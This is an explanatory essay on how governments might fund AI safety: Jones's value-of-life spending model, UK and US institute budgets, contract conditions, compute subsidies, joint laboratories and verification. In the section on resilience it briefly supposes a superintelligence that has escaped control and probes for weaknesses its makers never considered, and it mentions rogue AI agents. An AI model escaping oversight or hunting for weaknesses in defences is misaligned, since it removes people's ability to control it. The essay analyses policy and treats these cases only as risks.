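Markets reward some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The agencies pay for the mistakes, so they invest in preventing them, and competition generally makes them invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. The paper leaves out catastrophic risks, for which this incentive would probably be much weaker, since it depends on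 firms surviving an accident and paying for it.

A developer pays for safety research up front, but its competitors can use the discoveries for free, as with basic research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this probably leads to too little exploratory safety research, and that public grants remain essential. It also suggests requiring developers to buy insurance. If they had to insure one another through a company they owned jointly, they would share the cost of research to prevent losses, and the treasury would pay very little.

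### How much would be worth spending

US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They derive this "value of a statistical life" from what people will pay, or accept in pay, for small changes in their risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies it to AI:

1% risk of death × $10 million = $100,000 per person

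US output is about $85,000 per person a year, so removing a 1% risk would be worth more than a year's output. If the danger arises in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that this could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year. By the same method, the precaution that was worth $1 billion to the developer's shareholders would be worth about $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by giving up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP.

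The $100,000 is what complete safety would be worth, but money may not be able to buy it. In the main version of Jones's model, AI carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. If n is the number of years' worth of output that society spends,

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

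The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which makes n about 1.58 and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is an enormous price for a third of a percentage point, yet Jones counts only the lives of people already alive. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
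| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the best budget, as in the sixth row, because less money then removes most of what is removable.

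Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar brings more than a dollar of benefit. By Jones's approximation, it brings about $3 in the main version of the model. If the initial risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would bring 30 cents, and the best budget would be zero.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them. For the United States, 1% of GDP would be about $330 billion a year.

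### What the estimate depends on

Nobody knows how large the risk is. Jones regards 1% as a conservative estimate because AI researchers in a large survey gave median answers of 5% or 10%, though those answers are only opinions.

The effectiveness of spending is even less certain. In his simulations, Jones assumes that spending a year's output is equally likely to remove any share of the removable risk from zero to 99%, so on average it removes about half. The 8.1% average depends heavily on that assumption, and there is no history of spending on superintelligence to test it against. Someone who thinks researchers have no promising ideas for controlling a superintelligence would choose a figure near zero. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give an exact number.

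It is also unclear what governments would spend $330 billion a year on. There are few safety researchers, and Goolsbee's evidence on scientists' wages suggests that a sudden increase in funding would largely go to higher pay. In the Covid comparison, most of the cost was activity people gave up. Delaying a profitable AI system would also reduce output, so part of Jones's "spending" could be output lost to slower development, which would not appear in a budget.

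The model has a single decision-maker, whereas real countries share the danger. American spending on research does little to protect Americans if the accident happens in a Chinese laboratory that ignores the results. But Jones's calculation for the United States does not count the lives that this research might save abroad.

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similarly large number by a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even at the low end of experts' risk estimates, society should be willing to permanently give up at least 10% of its yearly consumption to avoid extinction by AI. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But their comparison assumes that the payment guarantees the good outcome, which no government spending can do.

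These models make it hard to defend spending almost nothing, unless one is confident that the risk is tiny or that the money wouldn't reduce it. They can't be used to set a budget.

### What governments spend now

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their dangers, has the largest budget of the government bodies with published figures. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the institute's American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, which implies a British budget of around $80 million.

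In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, but did not say over what period it would be spent. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists AI measures worth roughly £620 million in all, so the institute's share is about a fifth. Two thirds of the package is for security, but most of that is for defences against pathogens and hackers. The Budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

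The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems act as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). OpenAI later added £5.6 million, and the total passed £27 million (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). More than 60 projects shared the first round (UK AI Security Institute), which works out at about £450,000 each.

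The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It recently had to replace "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence". Its $10 million is 0.2% of the Genesis commitment and about 0.00003% of GDP. For fiscal 2026 Congress also directed at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Federal Budget IQ), though not all of that work concerns safety.

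The American centre has problems besides money. Associated Press reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and funding.

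Congress may increase the budget. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). House Republicans hope to pass a bill he co-wrote before Democrats take over the chamber on 3 January 2027. It would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. That is slightly more than the British institute's present budget and 2% of the Genesis commitment.

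In 2024, Canada announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million for an AI safety institute, so the institute's share was also about 2%. These shares are rough because they leave out safety research that universities and defence agencies fund from general budgets, and they include some ordinary security work done by the institutes.

Developers benefit from this spending. A government laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in a model can help its developer prevent an accident, and a good test result reassures customers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million from the state and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its scientists will probably become used to those companies' models, as may happen with Genesis.

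### Conditions on contracts and subsidies

A state can refuse to buy from or subsidise a developer unless the developer takes certain precautions. Subsidies often come with conditions. For example, chip makers that took money under the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years.

A company will accept a condition only if it costs less than the deal is worth. Suppose a developer makes a 20% profit, or $40 million, on a $200 million contract. It would agree to independent tests that cost $10 million. It would not agree to delay its next model if the delay cost $700 million, which is just 1% of annual revenue of $70 billion. A government can therefore use contracts of this size to obtain tests and incident reports, but not to slow development.

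Permits and electricity would give the state more leverage than such a contract, because delays can cost developers far more than the contract earns them. Britain is preparing a "Data Centre Covenant" with tests that strategic data centres will have to meet. But the examples in the Budget concern contributions to communities and to the country's economic interests, not the safety of the models that run there.

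The condition doesn't speed up AI, but the contract or permit that comes with it usually does, and the benefit still goes to the same firms. A government can avoid some of this by buying safety work directly. Britain has added £60 million to a procurement scheme that covers AI security and assurance as well as health care, which could support companies that check AI systems rather than those that build them.

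This approach also relies on officials wanting more safety, unlike the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Cheaper computing

Governments could subsidise computing in the hope that developers would use some of it for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined when this would work. In their model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which helps prevent a disaster:

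performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive a developer is, and α and β measure the returns to extra compute. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 4 means four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. The important number, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance improves. Jensen and his co-authors connect θ with the "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe.

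Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Cheaper compute lets it double the amount it uses for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 83%. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 74%, because the added performance increases the risk more than the added safety work reduces it. In general, making compute cheaper for every developer helps only if θ is below α ÷ β, and nobody knows whether that is true of frontier AI.

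A subsidy for one developer can be safer if it is large enough to create a commanding lead, much as in the model by Armstrong and co-authors. A smaller subsidy may do harm by speeding up a race that stays close. The result also assumes that developers want performance only in order to win, but companies can sell better models whether or not they are ahead.

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the most careful developer can increase the risk of disaster. When one developer was only somewhat more careful than its competitor, the subsidy could lead the competitor to neglect safety by more than the careful developer could offset. In the version where only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer was reliably better only when its competitor thought safety was trivially easy. The model is too complicated to solve with algebra, so these results come from computer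 calculations for selected values and are not proofs.

Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. A 1% levy on the four largest companies' planned capital spending would raise about $7 billion a year, over 700 times the American centre's budget. It would also make compute more expensive. In Jensen et al.'s model, higher compute prices make developers safer only when θ is high, but they would probably slow progress in capabilities a little regardless.

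Governments can also give compute to researchers who aren't competing to build the most advanced AI. The Alignment Project offers £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The credits don't directly help anyone build a stronger model, but the research they support might. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

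While chips are scarce, extra compute for safety has to come from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. A regulator can move compute to safety from either of the other uses. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when compute no longer needed for that research can go to customers. If customers would get more than 63.5% of all compute after that day, the delay does enough harm that the extra safety compute should come from customers' current share. Otherwise it should come from capability research too. At one frontier laboratory, at least 73% of compute spending goes on uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that capability research would then be the better source, however compute is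 divided afterwards.

In a scenario where full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers early reduces it to 51%. These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. But the model does show that if the state buys the extra safety compute, the developer can keep doing capability research at full speed, whereas a rule that moved compute out of capability research would slow that research. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell safety research from work that makes a model more capable.

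### A joint laboratory

Under some proposals, several countries would jointly fund one project, as twelve European states did when they founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. CERN's members contribute according to national income. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results available. This arrangement would suit safety research because a way to control a powerful model protects more people when more developers use it.

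CERN costs around 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, nearly twenty times as much as the UK AI Security Institute. Governments could easily share the cost of a joint AI laboratory on that scale, but getting access to the best AI would be harder. The strongest models belong to private firms, whereas no company had a better particle accelerator than CERN. The laboratory would have to study weaker models, persuade the firms to give it access to theirs, or build its own, and building its own would add another competitor to the race to develop advanced AI.

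"CERN for AI" can mean different kinds of laboratory. The European Commission compared its gigafactory fund to CERN, but the fund would speed up the development of AI capabilities and spend much of its money on American chips.

Intelsat, which 11 countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to a joint AGI project. Members voted in proportion to their shares, and the American member began with 61%. Forethought has suggested it as a model because a leading country might join a project it controlled. Such a project could reduce racing among its members. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and later built a rival network, and China would have similar reasons to stay out of an American-led AGI project. The project's contracts would probably go to the companies already leading in AI, because only they have the staff and chips.

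The Alignment Project is a very small version of a joint safety programme. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic (UK AI Security Institute). OpenAI provided about a fifth of its £27 million, so developers are paying for some of this public good themselves. They also learn early about research they can use, at a trivial cost for companies of their size.

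### Verification and resilience

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed ways for the government to prepare for AI that automates AI research, without yet deciding to slow that research down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues set five tests for these measures. They should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or clearly useful even if the danger never came. They also shouldn't put careful laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

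Two of their seven areas are technologies the state could help develop. Verification technology would let governments that distrust each other check that both were keeping to an agreement. Resilience means the ability to withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption, for example through better defences against hackers or quicker detection of new diseases.

Spending on resilience is less open to the objection that nobody knows whether safety spending works, because a system that detects new diseases is useful even if no AI ever designs a disease. Most of Britain's new security money is for resilience of this kind. But such spending can also create business for AI companies, since the British plans use AI agents to defend networks. Resilience would probably help least against a superintelligence that had escaped control, because it could look for weaknesses that its makers had never considered.

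Verification is less likely to speed up the development of capabilities, although chip makers might profit from selling hardware with monitoring built in. Verification would also make the agreements that Katzke and Futerman favour easier to reach. Another of the seven areas in the think tank's package is extending the American lead over China, to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations, so the package isn't purely about restraint.

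Companies are unlikely to pay for much verification themselves. Fist and colleagues want developers to publish more about how they automate research, and want Congress to require reports on risks and incidents, which would cost taxpayers little. But tools for checking a treaty have few customers until there is a treaty, so governments that want the tools ready in time will have to fund them before they agree on one.
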